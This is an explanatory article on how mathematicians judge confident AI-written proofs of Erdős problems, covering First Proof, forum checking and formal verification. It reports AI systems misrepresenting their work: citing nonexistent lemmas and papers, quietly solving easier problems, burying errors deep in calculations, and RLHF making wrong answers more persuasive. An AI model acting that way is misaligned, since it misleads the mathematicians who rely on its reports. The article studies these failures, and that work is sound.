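# How mathematicians judge confident AI-generated proofs of Erdős problems ("proof by intimidation")

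## What does "proof by intimidation" mean, and what did Live Science report?

"Proof by intimidation" is a mathematicians' joke about arguments that an audience accepts because the author sounds certain, even though no one listening has followed the steps. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, an article from February 2026, the mathematician Kit Yates applied the phrase to artificial intelligence. AI systems now produce long proofs in fluent, confident prose, and Yates asked whether those proofs can convince the world's top mathematicians. He was writing about mathematics in general, but the most sustained test of the question has been on the Erdős problems, a collection of puzzles that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in his papers and letters. Users of AI systems have been trying to solve them in batches since late 2025.

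### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes and nobody has proved. One example is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which is that for every whole number n greater than 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three fractions that each have 1 on top. For n = 5, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The survey *Egyptian Fractions* (2022) traces the conjecture to a 1950 paper in which Erdős credited it to himself and Ernst Straus.

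Computers can easily check individual cases. According to the survey, people had verified the conjecture up to 10¹⁷, and Mihnea and Dumitru (2025) extended that to 10¹⁸ in *Further verification and empirical evidence for the Erdős-Straus conjecture*. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because there are infinitely many whole numbers and the first failure could come just after the last case checked.

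A proof is a chain of reasoning that covers every case at once. For example, if the conjecture holds for a prime number p, multiplying each of the three denominators by k shows that it also holds for k times p. With k = 3, the line for 4/5 above becomes 4/15 = 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/60. It is therefore enough to prove the conjecture for primes. Louis Mordell proved it for every prime except, possibly, those that leave a remainder of 1, 121, 169, 289, 361 or 529 when divided by 840. A single n for which no three such fractions exist would refute the conjecture, even if it had held in billions of other cases.

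There is also a persuasive argument that the conjecture is true for all large n. Elementary methods settle so many families of numbers that, if the families overlap as randomly as they seem to, every large number should belong to at least one of them. *Egyptian Fractions* calls this argument heuristic because nobody has justified the assumption about how the families overlap. A less scrupulous writer could make it read very much like a proof by dropping the word "heuristic" and using more confident verbs.

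Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from text to predict the next word. With further training, they can write answers to mathematical questions, including proofs. An LLM's answer to an unsolved problem is only a candidate solution until a competent person or a proof-checking program has checked it.

### Erdős and Bloom's catalogue

Erdős, who died in 1996, spent years at a time living out of a suitcase and staying with colleagues, and he posed problems wherever he went. He offered his own money for solutions to many of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars, depending roughly on how hard or important he thought the problem was. A foundation still honours the prizes, but only after a reputable journal has published the solution.

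For decades nobody had all the Erdős problems in one place. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 because he kept losing track of which ones people had solved. He told Quanta Magazine, for *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, that he put the list online for his own convenience and half expected nobody else to use it. The site, erdosproblems.com, opened with a couple of hundred problems. It had nearly 1,000 by August 2025, when Bloom added a comment section at colleagues' suggestion.

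The comments made the list a place where strangers examine each other's arguments. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and never quite finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on Problem 1102 that he had worked out without AI. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known mathematician alive, replied that he had found a flaw. They discussed it until Tao wrote that he now saw how the argument worked. This was the opposite of proof by intimidation, because Tao accepted the argument even though he had far more authority than van Doorn.

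On 17 October 2026, a tracker called *Erdős problems in the AI era* listed 1,221 problems in the database, 576 of them resolved and 645 unresolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AI systems on 68 conjectures, including the Erdős–Straus conjecture, that Bloom had picked as the most difficult and interesting still open in August 2026. Solvers had resolved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the running record kept by Epoch AI, the research group that hosts the test. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

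The label "open" on Bloom's site reflects his current belief about a problem. In a disclaimer under each open problem, he says that literature he does not know of may solve it in part or completely, and in his FAQ he tells readers not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is in fact unsolved. He also warns that he has sometimes reworded what Erdős wrote where the original was hard to follow, and asks people to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content.

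Two young AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, learned what the disclaimer meant in practice. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333 and said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that an LLM had resolved entirely on its own and that no human had resolved before. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős that already contained a resolution.

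### From a lecture hall to Berkeley

The joke about "proof by intimidation" is much older than AI-generated proofs. In his 1997 memoir, the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota credited it to Mark Kac, who was describing the probabilist William Feller's lectures. Feller lectured loudly, filled the board with one huge formula and hand-waved through much of the rest. If somebody interrupted to point out a glaring mistake, he went red and raised his voice, and he reportedly once asked the objector to leave the room. Rota added that Feller's main idea was never wrong, which people tend to leave out when they retell the joke. Feller's proofs had holes, but the confidence he had earned over his career was a fair guide to whether a result was true.

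Mathematicians now use "proof by intimidation" more loosely, for any argument that says "clearly" or "it is trivial that" instead of giving a reason. Readers then have to work out the reason themselves. In the nineteenth century, Nathaniel Bowditch complained that whenever he met "Thus it plainly appears" in Pierre-Simon Laplace's work, he knew he would need hours and perhaps days of hard study to find out how it plainly appeared.

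People began applying the phrase to AI after a meeting in Berkeley, California, in May 2025. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* gives the fullest account. Epoch AI was assembling FrontierMath, a set of mathematics questions with unpublished solutions for testing AI systems, and OpenAI had commissioned the first 300. OpenAI's model o4-mini could already answer about a fifth of them. Epoch AI therefore wanted a tier of questions that even academic mathematicians would find hard, and invited 30 mathematicians to finish it over a weekend. They worked in groups of six on problems that they could solve but hoped the model could not. Each question that o4-mini failed earned its author $7,500. Participants in the project had agreed to communicate only through the messaging app Signal because they feared that e-mail might end up in a model's training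 data.

The group found ten questions that stopped the model, but people remembered the problems it solved. Ken Ono, a number theorist then at the University of Virginia and one of the meeting's leaders, gave o4-mini a problem that he considered good doctoral work. He watched it go through the literature, try a simplified version, and reach a correct solution in about ten minutes. Its answer ended with a statement that no citation was necessary because it had computed the mystery number itself. That statement would have read the same if the solution had been wrong, which bothered Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. "There's proof by induction, proof by contradiction and then proof by intimidation," he told the magazine, adding the old joke to two standard methods of proof. He said that people get scared when somebody speaks with enough authority, and he thought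 o4-mini had mastered the technique.

He was giving an impression. The article contains no case of a wrong answer from o4-mini that took in anybody in the room, and the mathematicians there were unusually hard to fool, since they had written the questions and knew how to solve them. Ono's recollection a year later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), makes the worry more concrete. The model might not get the right answer to a research-level problem, he said, "but it said the right things and it knew the right papers". A beginning graduate student would need months to reach that level of conversation. (Ono had a working relationship with the field he was describing: he was a freelance consultant to Epoch AI at the time of the meeting, and has since joined Axiom Math, a start-up that develops tools for verifying proofs and in which he holds shares.)

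### What Yates reported

Live Science also carried the Berkeley story, including He's remark, under the title *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. Yates, a professor of mathematical biology and public engagement at the University of Bath, opens his own article with the same meeting and then asks other mathematicians about the problem.

Tao told him that AI is much better at sounding right than at being right, and that good mathematical writing is no longer a sign of good mathematics. He also warned that an AI system with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to reach it. He proposed making AI systems write their proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. He said this solves most of the problem in principle.

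Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal suspects that some well-known and closely scrutinised human proofs also have faults, and said that famous papers have been wrong because of small slips of language. Yates builds on this to describe proof as partly social, since a result counts as proved when other mathematicians have analysed it and judged it correct. They can be mistaken for a while, as they were about Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, which had a gap.

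Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London took up formal checking because he distrusted human proofs, well before AI-generated proofs were a concern. He imagines a loop in which an AI system writes a proof in Lean, Lean flags the errors, and the system tries again. He is not very alarmed by proofs that no single person understands. Some papers already have twenty authors who each understand only a part, and the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which upset people in the 1970s, is now in textbooks.

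Marc Lackenby of the University of Oxford expects AI to be good at finding links between distant areas of mathematics. He grants that if a machine one day proposes, tests and verifies a proof with no human help, it will have proved something, but he wonders what the point would be.

Tao and Buzzard are answering a different worry from Lackenby's. A formal check can remove the danger that a confident proof is false, but it doesn't help a reader who can't learn anything from the certified proof.

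The article offers well-informed opinions without measurements. Yates doesn't say how often AI-generated proofs turn out to be wrong or how many hours it takes to check them. His examples are famous theorems and one famous open question, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He uses it to show why it matters whether a proof can be trusted, and mentions better scheduling and faster chip design as gains. Those gains would require a proof that the answer is yes and practical methods based on it, but most specialists expect the answer to be no. He doesn't discuss any individual Erdős problem, although Barreto's Christmas announcement had put Yates's question to a practical test some weeks earlier.

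### Five questions about a claimed solution

At Berkeley, the people judging o4-mini could compare its answers with their own. An open problem, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, has no known answer to grade against. Convincing a mathematician then involves several judgements about a claimed solution to an Erdős problem: whether it is correct, whether it answers the question Erdős intended, whether it is new, whether it matters, and whether anyone understands it. A solution can pass some of these and fail others.

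A proof is correct if each step follows from the ones before, which expert readers or a proof checker can establish. But a correct proof may prove a different statement from the one intended. Problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, and mathematicians measure density in more than one way. In 2026, an AI system disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under another, while a third version remained open. Checking the logic could not show which definition Erdős had in mind.

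Checking whether a proof is new means searching the literature for an earlier published solution, and the proof for Problem 333 failed that check. Novelty is often a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from a model reproducing a solution from its training data to a model recombining known techniques in a way that would count as respectable research if a person did it. They note that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small adjustment of existing methods that everyone had missed.

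Erdős problems vary enormously in importance. In the same month as Yates's article, Scientific American quoted a mathematician who said that most are individual puzzles whose solutions need not have broader implications. Adamczewski and Bloom agree that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and that human mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. They make an exception for a few, including the unit distance problem, a 1946 question about points in the plane. Mathematicians had written numerous papers about it before an OpenAI model settled it in May 2026.

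A proof can be correct, new and important before mathematicians understand it well, as Problem 1 shows. Erdős posed it in 1931, at eighteen, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this with a construction that gets below any given fraction once n is large enough, and Lean verified the proof. This resolved what was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. But the argument in its present form doesn't show how large n has to be, and Bloom, trying to see why it works, recast it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points that he found a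 more natural setting. He and Adamczewski write that this proof and four others from the same model have not yet been properly "digested". They describe the explanations on the website as placeholders until human experts write a paper with the full details and context.

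## Why can a wrong AI-generated proof look right?

Mathematicians see more claimed proofs than they have time to check line by line, so they use shortcuts to decide which ones deserve a careful reading. One of the oldest is judging the quality of the writing. Tao told Live Science that AI has made this an unreliable signal.

### The broken signal

Tao said that bad mathematicians used to be bad mathematical writers too, and would "emphasize the wrong things". Somebody who doesn't understand a problem doesn't know which part is hard, so they may spend three pages on a routine calculation and one line on the step where everybody else got stuck. An expert can spot that in minutes without checking any of the mathematics.

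Good writing was also a sign that the author had worked through the problem. As Tao (2025) explained on the Lean community's message board, people find a proof by trying strategies, failing, and comparing their work with earlier papers, and some of what they learn shapes the order of the argument and the choice of notation. An LLM trained on a vast number of such papers can reproduce their polish whether or not its own argument is sound.

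If LLMs make wrong proofs read as well as correct ones, readers can no longer use good writing as a sign of correctness. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 claimed proofs are correct. Nine of the 10 correct proofs are well written, but only 9 of the 90 wrong ones are, so a well-written proof has a 50% chance of being correct. Now suppose LLMs polish the wrong proofs until 81 of the 90 are well written. Then only 9 of the 90 well-written proofs are correct, or 10%, the same as for all claimed proofs.

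Style helped mathematicians decide whose proofs to read, though it never established that a proof was correct. Without that help, they must either read many more wrong proofs closely or stop reading strangers' work, which would shut out people like van Doorn.

### What training rewards

Tao also remarked that AI systems cheat to reach a goal. The way companies train them may be enough to explain this, without assuming they have a motive.

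Much of a model's mathematical training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that score well. There are too many attempts to score by hand, so the scoring has to be automatic, which favours questions with a short final answer. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that FrontierMath's questions suit this kind of training because their answers are whole numbers or formulas.

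A program that checks only the final answer can't detect faulty reasoning behind a correct one. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. That trick fails on almost every other fraction, so a model that relied on it would lose points and training would tend to remove it. But a model that works out a few small cases and guesses the pattern will often get full marks without proving that the pattern always holds, so that habit can survive training.

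The alternative is to reward whatever a grader approves of, which favours answers that the grader can't fault. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. People had between three and ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the texts and 18 on the programs. The experiment shows that this kind of training can make answers more persuasive without making them more correct. But it used 2024 models and hurried judges who weren't assessing proofs, and it can't show that the training caused any particular error in a proof two years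 later.

### One false step

A wrong proof can be almost entirely correct. For example, the proof below is for a false claim about unit fractions, which are fractions with 1 on top. The claim is that there is a fixed number N such that every fraction between 0 and 1 is a sum of at most N different unit fractions.

Take any fraction a/b between 0 and 1, and subtract the largest unit fraction that fits, 1/k. This leaves (ak − b)/bk. Because 1/(k − 1) was too big to fit, a(k − 1) is less than b, so the new numerator, ak − b, is less than a. Subtract the largest unit fraction that fits into the remainder, and the numerator goes down again. Positive whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the process stops. For 4/5, it removes 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/20. The unit fractions are all different, because each remainder is smaller than the unit fraction just removed. Let N be the number of subtractions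 required. Then N unit fractions are always enough.

Everything before the last two sentences is correct, and it proves that every fraction between 0 and 1 is a sum of finitely many different unit fractions. The mistake is in "Let N be the number of subtractions required", because that number depends on the fraction. The largest sum below 1 is 5/6 for two different unit fractions and 41/42 for three, so 42/43 needs at least four. For any N, the fractions close enough to 1 need more than N terms.

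This mistake is easy to miss. The algebra in the middle takes effort to check and turns out to be right, so the reader reaches the end reassured and a little tired. "Let N be" looks like routine setup. Trying examples doesn't help either, since each one has a valid N. To catch the mistake, the reader has to stop at a sentence with no calculation in it and ask what N depends on.

LLMs have made the same slip in research mathematics. Paul Nelson of Aarhus University asked an LLM whether there must be a single object W that works for every object π in a certain family. In some attempts, the LLM constructed a different W for each π, which solves a much easier problem with a well-known solution. According to Nelson, some of those answers included a note that the problem solved was weaker, and others didn't.

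### First Proof, round one

Nelson's question was one of ten in First Proof, which eleven mathematicians set up to test whether AI systems can prove research-level statements without an expert's help. They took the questions, mostly lemmas (small results used to prove larger ones), from their own unpublished work. Each had a human proof of roughly five pages or less. None of the proofs was online, except for a rough sketch of the first question's proof on Martin Hairer's homepage. The team released the questions on 5 February 2026, invited anyone to try them, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week.

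The team also ran its own tests on the best public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Joseph Howlett reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Scientific American, 2026) that the models could produce confident proofs for every problem, but only those for Questions 9 and 10 were correct. Tammy Kolda, who had set Question 10, found the answer more efficient than her own solution, although it failed to cite an earlier paper that contained the main idea. There was at least one exception to the models' confidence. ChatGPT responded to Question 6 that it couldn't settle the question, and gave a correct partial result instead.

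The question-setters' notes on the wrong answers are the most useful part of the exercise. One answer to Question 1 cited Hairer's sketch as if it were a detailed proof. For Question 5, several answers cited lemmas that don't exist, and one attributed a result to a paper that doesn't exist. A common response to Question 3 replaced the problem with a similar one that had already been solved, which is close to what Tao means by cheating. The proofs for Question 7 used a general theorem that is false. Shmuel Weinberger refuted it by sliding the number line along itself, which moves every point, while the theorem requires at least one point to stay fixed.

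Abouzaid's experience with Question 8 shows that an error can be hard to find even for someone who knows it is there. The question concerned smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The best answers smoothed it near each corner and then glued the pieces together. Abouzaid saw at once that there must be a gap, because they never discussed whether the pieces were compatible. In one answer, he found the gap only after a careful reading. It was the claim in Step 3 that one can choose separate regions around the edges and around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner, so the regions have to overlap.

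OpenAI entered an unreleased model and posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five: 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company had also thought its answer to number 2, Nelson's question, was likely to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. That wrong answer had persuaded people who build the models and had every reason to check it, whereas no wrong answer is known to have fooled anyone at the Berkeley meeting.

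OpenAI's entry had some human help. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of proofs after expert feedback, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a system that writes, checks and revises proofs, and said that no human had intervened. Aletheia appeared to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos believed that they had solved Questions 3 and 10 with AI, subject to an audit. Amateurs and other mathematicians also entered. Once the disputes had settled, Howlett (2026) reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the companies had together solved eight of the ten problems, at least partially, and that public models had solved three.

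Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had no part in organising First Proof, thought this was better than he had expected, but he also said that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". He told Howlett that the garbage is hard to read because the models overstate the published results they cite and bury crucial mistakes deep in tedious calculations. Students don't make errors on purpose, Litt said, whereas "the models are not very honest". A teacher expects the errors in a student's proof to be where the student got confused, but in an LLM's proof they may be where a reader is least likely to look.

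Abouzaid, who ran into a similar problem, was tempted to say that no human who knew what all the words meant would make such a mistake. Experts normally take fluent use of technical language as evidence of competence, but here it misled them. The first round had no formal grading, only a message board, and the organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Department of Mathematics.

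### The refereed rounds

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic "harnesses", programs that call a model many times and make it check its work. The four systems gave 39 answers to ten new problems. Two or three referees read each answer without knowing which system had written it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4.

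The referees repeatedly found that the answers covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest steps, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the result. Tao's terrible mathematician writes the same way. So I expect the old signal still has some value for a specialist who already knows which step is hard, but a reader from a neighbouring field sees only the meticulous detail.

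The proof in one answer to Problem 3 depended on two lemmas, both described as consequences of published work. Neither seems to appear in the cited papers, and the referees constructed a counterexample to the first. All three referees recommended rejection, even though the answer also contained several correct results.

Some correct answers were also badly written. In one solution to Problem 1, every technical detail was right, but a referee called the overview of the proof strategy misleading at best. Another solution was so pedantic that the referees had trouble following it.

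The third round followed in October, again with ten new problems and about 30 referees. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so that leaving a problem blank would score better than giving a wrong answer. The academic harness ProofCouncil got nine problems right, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no harness, got seven, each two more than in June. Tao had warned that AI-generated proofs would always look convincing, but a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition.

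The negative marks seem to have affected at least one entry. Siege, which Anthropic built on its model Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five of the problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). That is a modest success rate for a system that chose which problems to answer, but the referees had two bad proofs to read instead of as many as seven. Every answer submitted by the entry based on Kimi K3, a model anybody can download, contained major errors.

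### Asking another model to check

An AI checker might find these errors when people miss them, and the second round supplied proofs for testing this. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) discarded one error-prone system's answers, then every answer on which the referees had disagreed. That left 16 of about 30 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The referees had therefore disagreed about nearly half, although in some cases only over whether a correct proof needed minor revisions.

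An AI checker can miss the same errors as the proof's author. Shurui Liu of Stanford University, who helps develop AI systems for proving and checking theorems, observes that models, like human authors, treat their own proofs as correct. His *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed for twelve rounds without finding an error. His group's checker, OSVerify, then found one. OSVerify ran on an older model, but it uses one agent to propose errors and another to confirm them. A system that has to look for errors seems to do better than one that gives an overall verdict, though this is one example from the checker's developers.

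A strict checker can also reject good proofs. Aletheia produced two proofs for Question 7 of the first round, one valid and one invalid. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) failed to validate the valid one in three attempts. That proof didn't state that the groups in question are "linear", which is a gap if the proof is read literally, but specialists in the area take this for granted.

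### How far the warnings still hold

Human proofs can also be wrong and persuasive. Wiles's flawed first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was met with applause, champagne and newspaper headlines in 1993, and he needed another year to repair it. His listeners had good reasons to believe him, including his record.

In October 2026 OpenAI released its model's work on 372 problems, and within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider repairs on that scale normal at the frontier, so the error rate may not be unusual for difficult mathematics. But that count included only the errors found in the first few days. OSVerify later reported mistakes in all eleven of the preprints on which Liu gives results, which suggests that the early count was too low. A mistake in a preprint may be easy to fix, so this doesn't mean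 that eleven theorems are false.

The warnings from the Berkeley meeting in May 2025 were about a model that was better at writing fluently than at mathematics. That gap has since narrowed a great deal. On First Proof's problems, the best public models got two out of ten right in February 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got five in June, and GPT-6 Astra got seven in October. The problems and the grading changed each time, so these scores don't form a proper trend. A confident proof from Astra on a problem of this kind is now more likely to be right than wrong, but readers still can't tell from the prose which proofs are wrong.

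First Proof's problems also have an advantage over open problems, because a mathematician has already found a short proof of each. OpenAI's model produced claimed results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it tried, and Google DeepMind's earlier survey of 700 Erdős problems had a much lower yield. If a system attempts thousands of problems and somebody shares every answer that reads well, most of those answers could be wrong even when the system is very good. A company that filters the answers first can do much better, but readers then have to rely on its filter.

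For some of the strongest results, mathematicians no longer have to rely on the prose to judge whether the logic is sound. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude in November 2026 as some 17 million lines of Lean, with a short explanatory note. A computer can check those lines regardless of how well they read, but Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that somebody still has to confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

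## How is a claimed solution to an Erdős problem checked?

Most claims begin as a comment on the problem's page at erdosproblems.com. Other users check the argument for mistakes, discuss whether it answers the question Erdős meant, and search for an earlier solution. Somebody may also formalise the proof by translating it into Lean. If the claim survives, Bloom updates the problem's status, and a public wiki that Tao set up records what the AI contributed. These steps often overlap. The search for earlier solutions got much more attention after an OpenAI executive's false announcement in October 2025.

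### Ten "unsolved" problems

One evening that month, according to Scientific American, the Columbia University mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of Problem 339. The model found a published solution on the first attempt. The problem concerns a set of whole numbers from which you can make every large number by adding at most r members. The question is whether the numbers you can make from exactly r different members must form a positive share of all whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed it in a 100-page paper full of other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, and any of them could have contained the answer. People on the forum had been discussing the problem without knowing that somebody had solved it.

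Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then asked GPT-5 about every problem marked "open" on the site, and told it to look for a solution despite the label. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others. Sellke announced, correctly, that the ten were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and "open" had only ever meant that he knew of no published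 solution. He added that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was impressive enough that no one needed to describe it as something else.

The ten solutions had gone unnoticed for ordinary reasons. Christian Pommerenke answered Problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief remark between two theorems, and even the published review of his paper did not mention it. Most of the work behind the remark was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general result in different terms and never mentions Erdős, so searching for the problem's wording would probably not have found it.

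After this, Bloom, Tao and others began to post their failed searches as well. If several people ask different AI systems for an earlier solution and find none, the problem's page now often has a record of it. Bubeck and colleagues call this a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution. The certificate is soft because it depends on how well people and their tools searched.

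They also describe a case unrelated to Erdős that shows why checkers can't rely on the model that wrote a proof to name its sources. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it gave them an elegant and correct proof of half of the answer. Guruswami and Gopalan later learned that Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof nearly three years before. When they started over and asked GPT-5 Pro for any information on the question, it cited Alon's paper.

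### Posting and reading

Barreto and Price, the two enthusiasts who announced Problem 333, worked through the open problems in batches. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price then gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. He told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself. Posts like theirs therefore reach the forum as candidate solutions, and the first person able to judge one is often a stranger who reads it there.

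An expert reader first checks the steps where proofs of that kind tend to fail. When Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a proof for Problem 281 in January 2026, Tao checked how it handled limits and quantifiers (the phrases "for every" and "there exists"). The false proof about unit fractions above swaps the order of two quantifiers. Tao found no such mistake in the proof for Problem 281, and said this impressed him more than the method did.

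Readers also have to open the papers that a proof cites. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked the answers from Google DeepMind's survey of 700 open Erdős problems. For Problem 652, the company's system Aletheia cited "Theorem 2.1" of a 1992 paper by János Pach and Micha Sharir. The checkers couldn't find any such theorem, but they found a similar one in a 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians, with exponents of 3/5 and 4/5 where Aletheia had 2/3 and 2/3. Aletheia's calculation was therefore wrong, but the argument still worked with the correct exponents, so the false citation alone was not a good reason to reject the proof's idea.

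### Which question did Erdős mean?

Problem 728 is about factorials. The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 3! = 6. Erdős wanted to know how far a + b can exceed n when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 work, because 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. He had already proved that if a! × b! divides n! alone, a + b can exceed n by at most about a constant times the logarithm of n. The extra factor (a + b − n)! in Problem 728 makes the divisibility easier to achieve.

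The problem was too easy as the website worded it. It required a and b to be at least some fixed fraction of n, and a + b − n to be larger than a given multiple of log n. But if a = n, then a + b − n is just b, and the divisibility condition becomes that n! × b! divides itself, which is always true. Choosing b = n as well makes a + b − n equal to n, which exceeds any given multiple of log n once n is large. These choices answer the question as written without showing anything interesting about factorials.

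There are two closely related ways to repair it. One is to put an upper limit on the excess too, so that a + b − n must lie between C₁ log n and C₂ log n for given constants C₁ and C₂. Google DeepMind uses this version in its library of formal statements, and notes on the page *Erdős Problem 728* that the website's version was trivial without the limit. The other is to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for a small fixed fraction ε, so that neither can be close to n. The theorem in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, by Sothanaphan (2026), includes both restrictions.

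Barreto posted a proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, had turned it into a Lean proof. No one seriously doubted the logic, but the proof settled only one reading of a vague question. The forum's users agreed to treat it as a partial result and worked out which version they considered the real problem. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It answered yes, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January.

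If people choose the "intended" version of a problem after seeing a proof, they may be tempted to choose whatever the proof establishes. In this case, though, they asked for more than the first proof gave. Adamczewski and Bloom faced a similar choice for their benchmark when a problem contained several candidate questions, and they picked the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

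Some flawed statements are harder to notice. Problem 654 asks whether, in any set of points in the plane with no four on a circle, one point must have nearly as many different distances to the others as there are points. Aletheia found a simple counterexample with all the points on two perpendicular lines. But in earlier papers Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out that construction. Feng and colleagues therefore counted it as only a partial answer, even though it fully answered the question on the website. For Problem 75, a question about infinite graphs, Bloom had accurately copied a statement in which Erdős himself had made a mistake. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers. The team learned this only after consulting outside experts, when it already had a correct proof of the flawed version.

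### How the proof of Problem 728 works

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so a and b are both close to half of n, and k is the excess. After cancelling, the condition is that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. These numbers are called binomial coefficients. With m = 3 and k = 2, they are 10 and 20, so the condition holds. This is the earlier example with 5, 3 and 6. With m = 4 and k = 2, they are 15 and 70, so the condition fails.

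The proof compares two such numbers one prime p at a time, by counting how often p divides each. Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the count for the second number equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In base 3, for example, 4 is written as 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carries, so 3 doesn't divide 70. But 3 does divide 15, so m = 4 fails.

For the first number, the count is at most the highest power of p that divides any one of m + 1, m + 2, ..., m + k. So it is enough to find an m that produces many carries in base p and isn't followed too closely by a multiple of an unusually high power of p.

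Primes p above 2k cause no trouble, because if a power pʲ divides one of the k numbers just after m, the last j digits of m in base p are all more than half of p, and each forces a carry.

For the smaller primes, the proof counts the bad choices of m. It takes k to be roughly a constant times log M and considers every whole number m from M to 2M, which gives M + 1 choices. For most of them, a good share of the digits are large enough to force a carry, so the number of carries grows at least as fast as log M divided by log log M. The powers of p that divide the numbers just after m are usually much smaller, on the order of log log M. A choice of m is bad if it has too few carries or too high a power nearby. Adding up the bad choices for every prime up to 2k gives fewer than M + 1, so at least one m works for all these primes at once.

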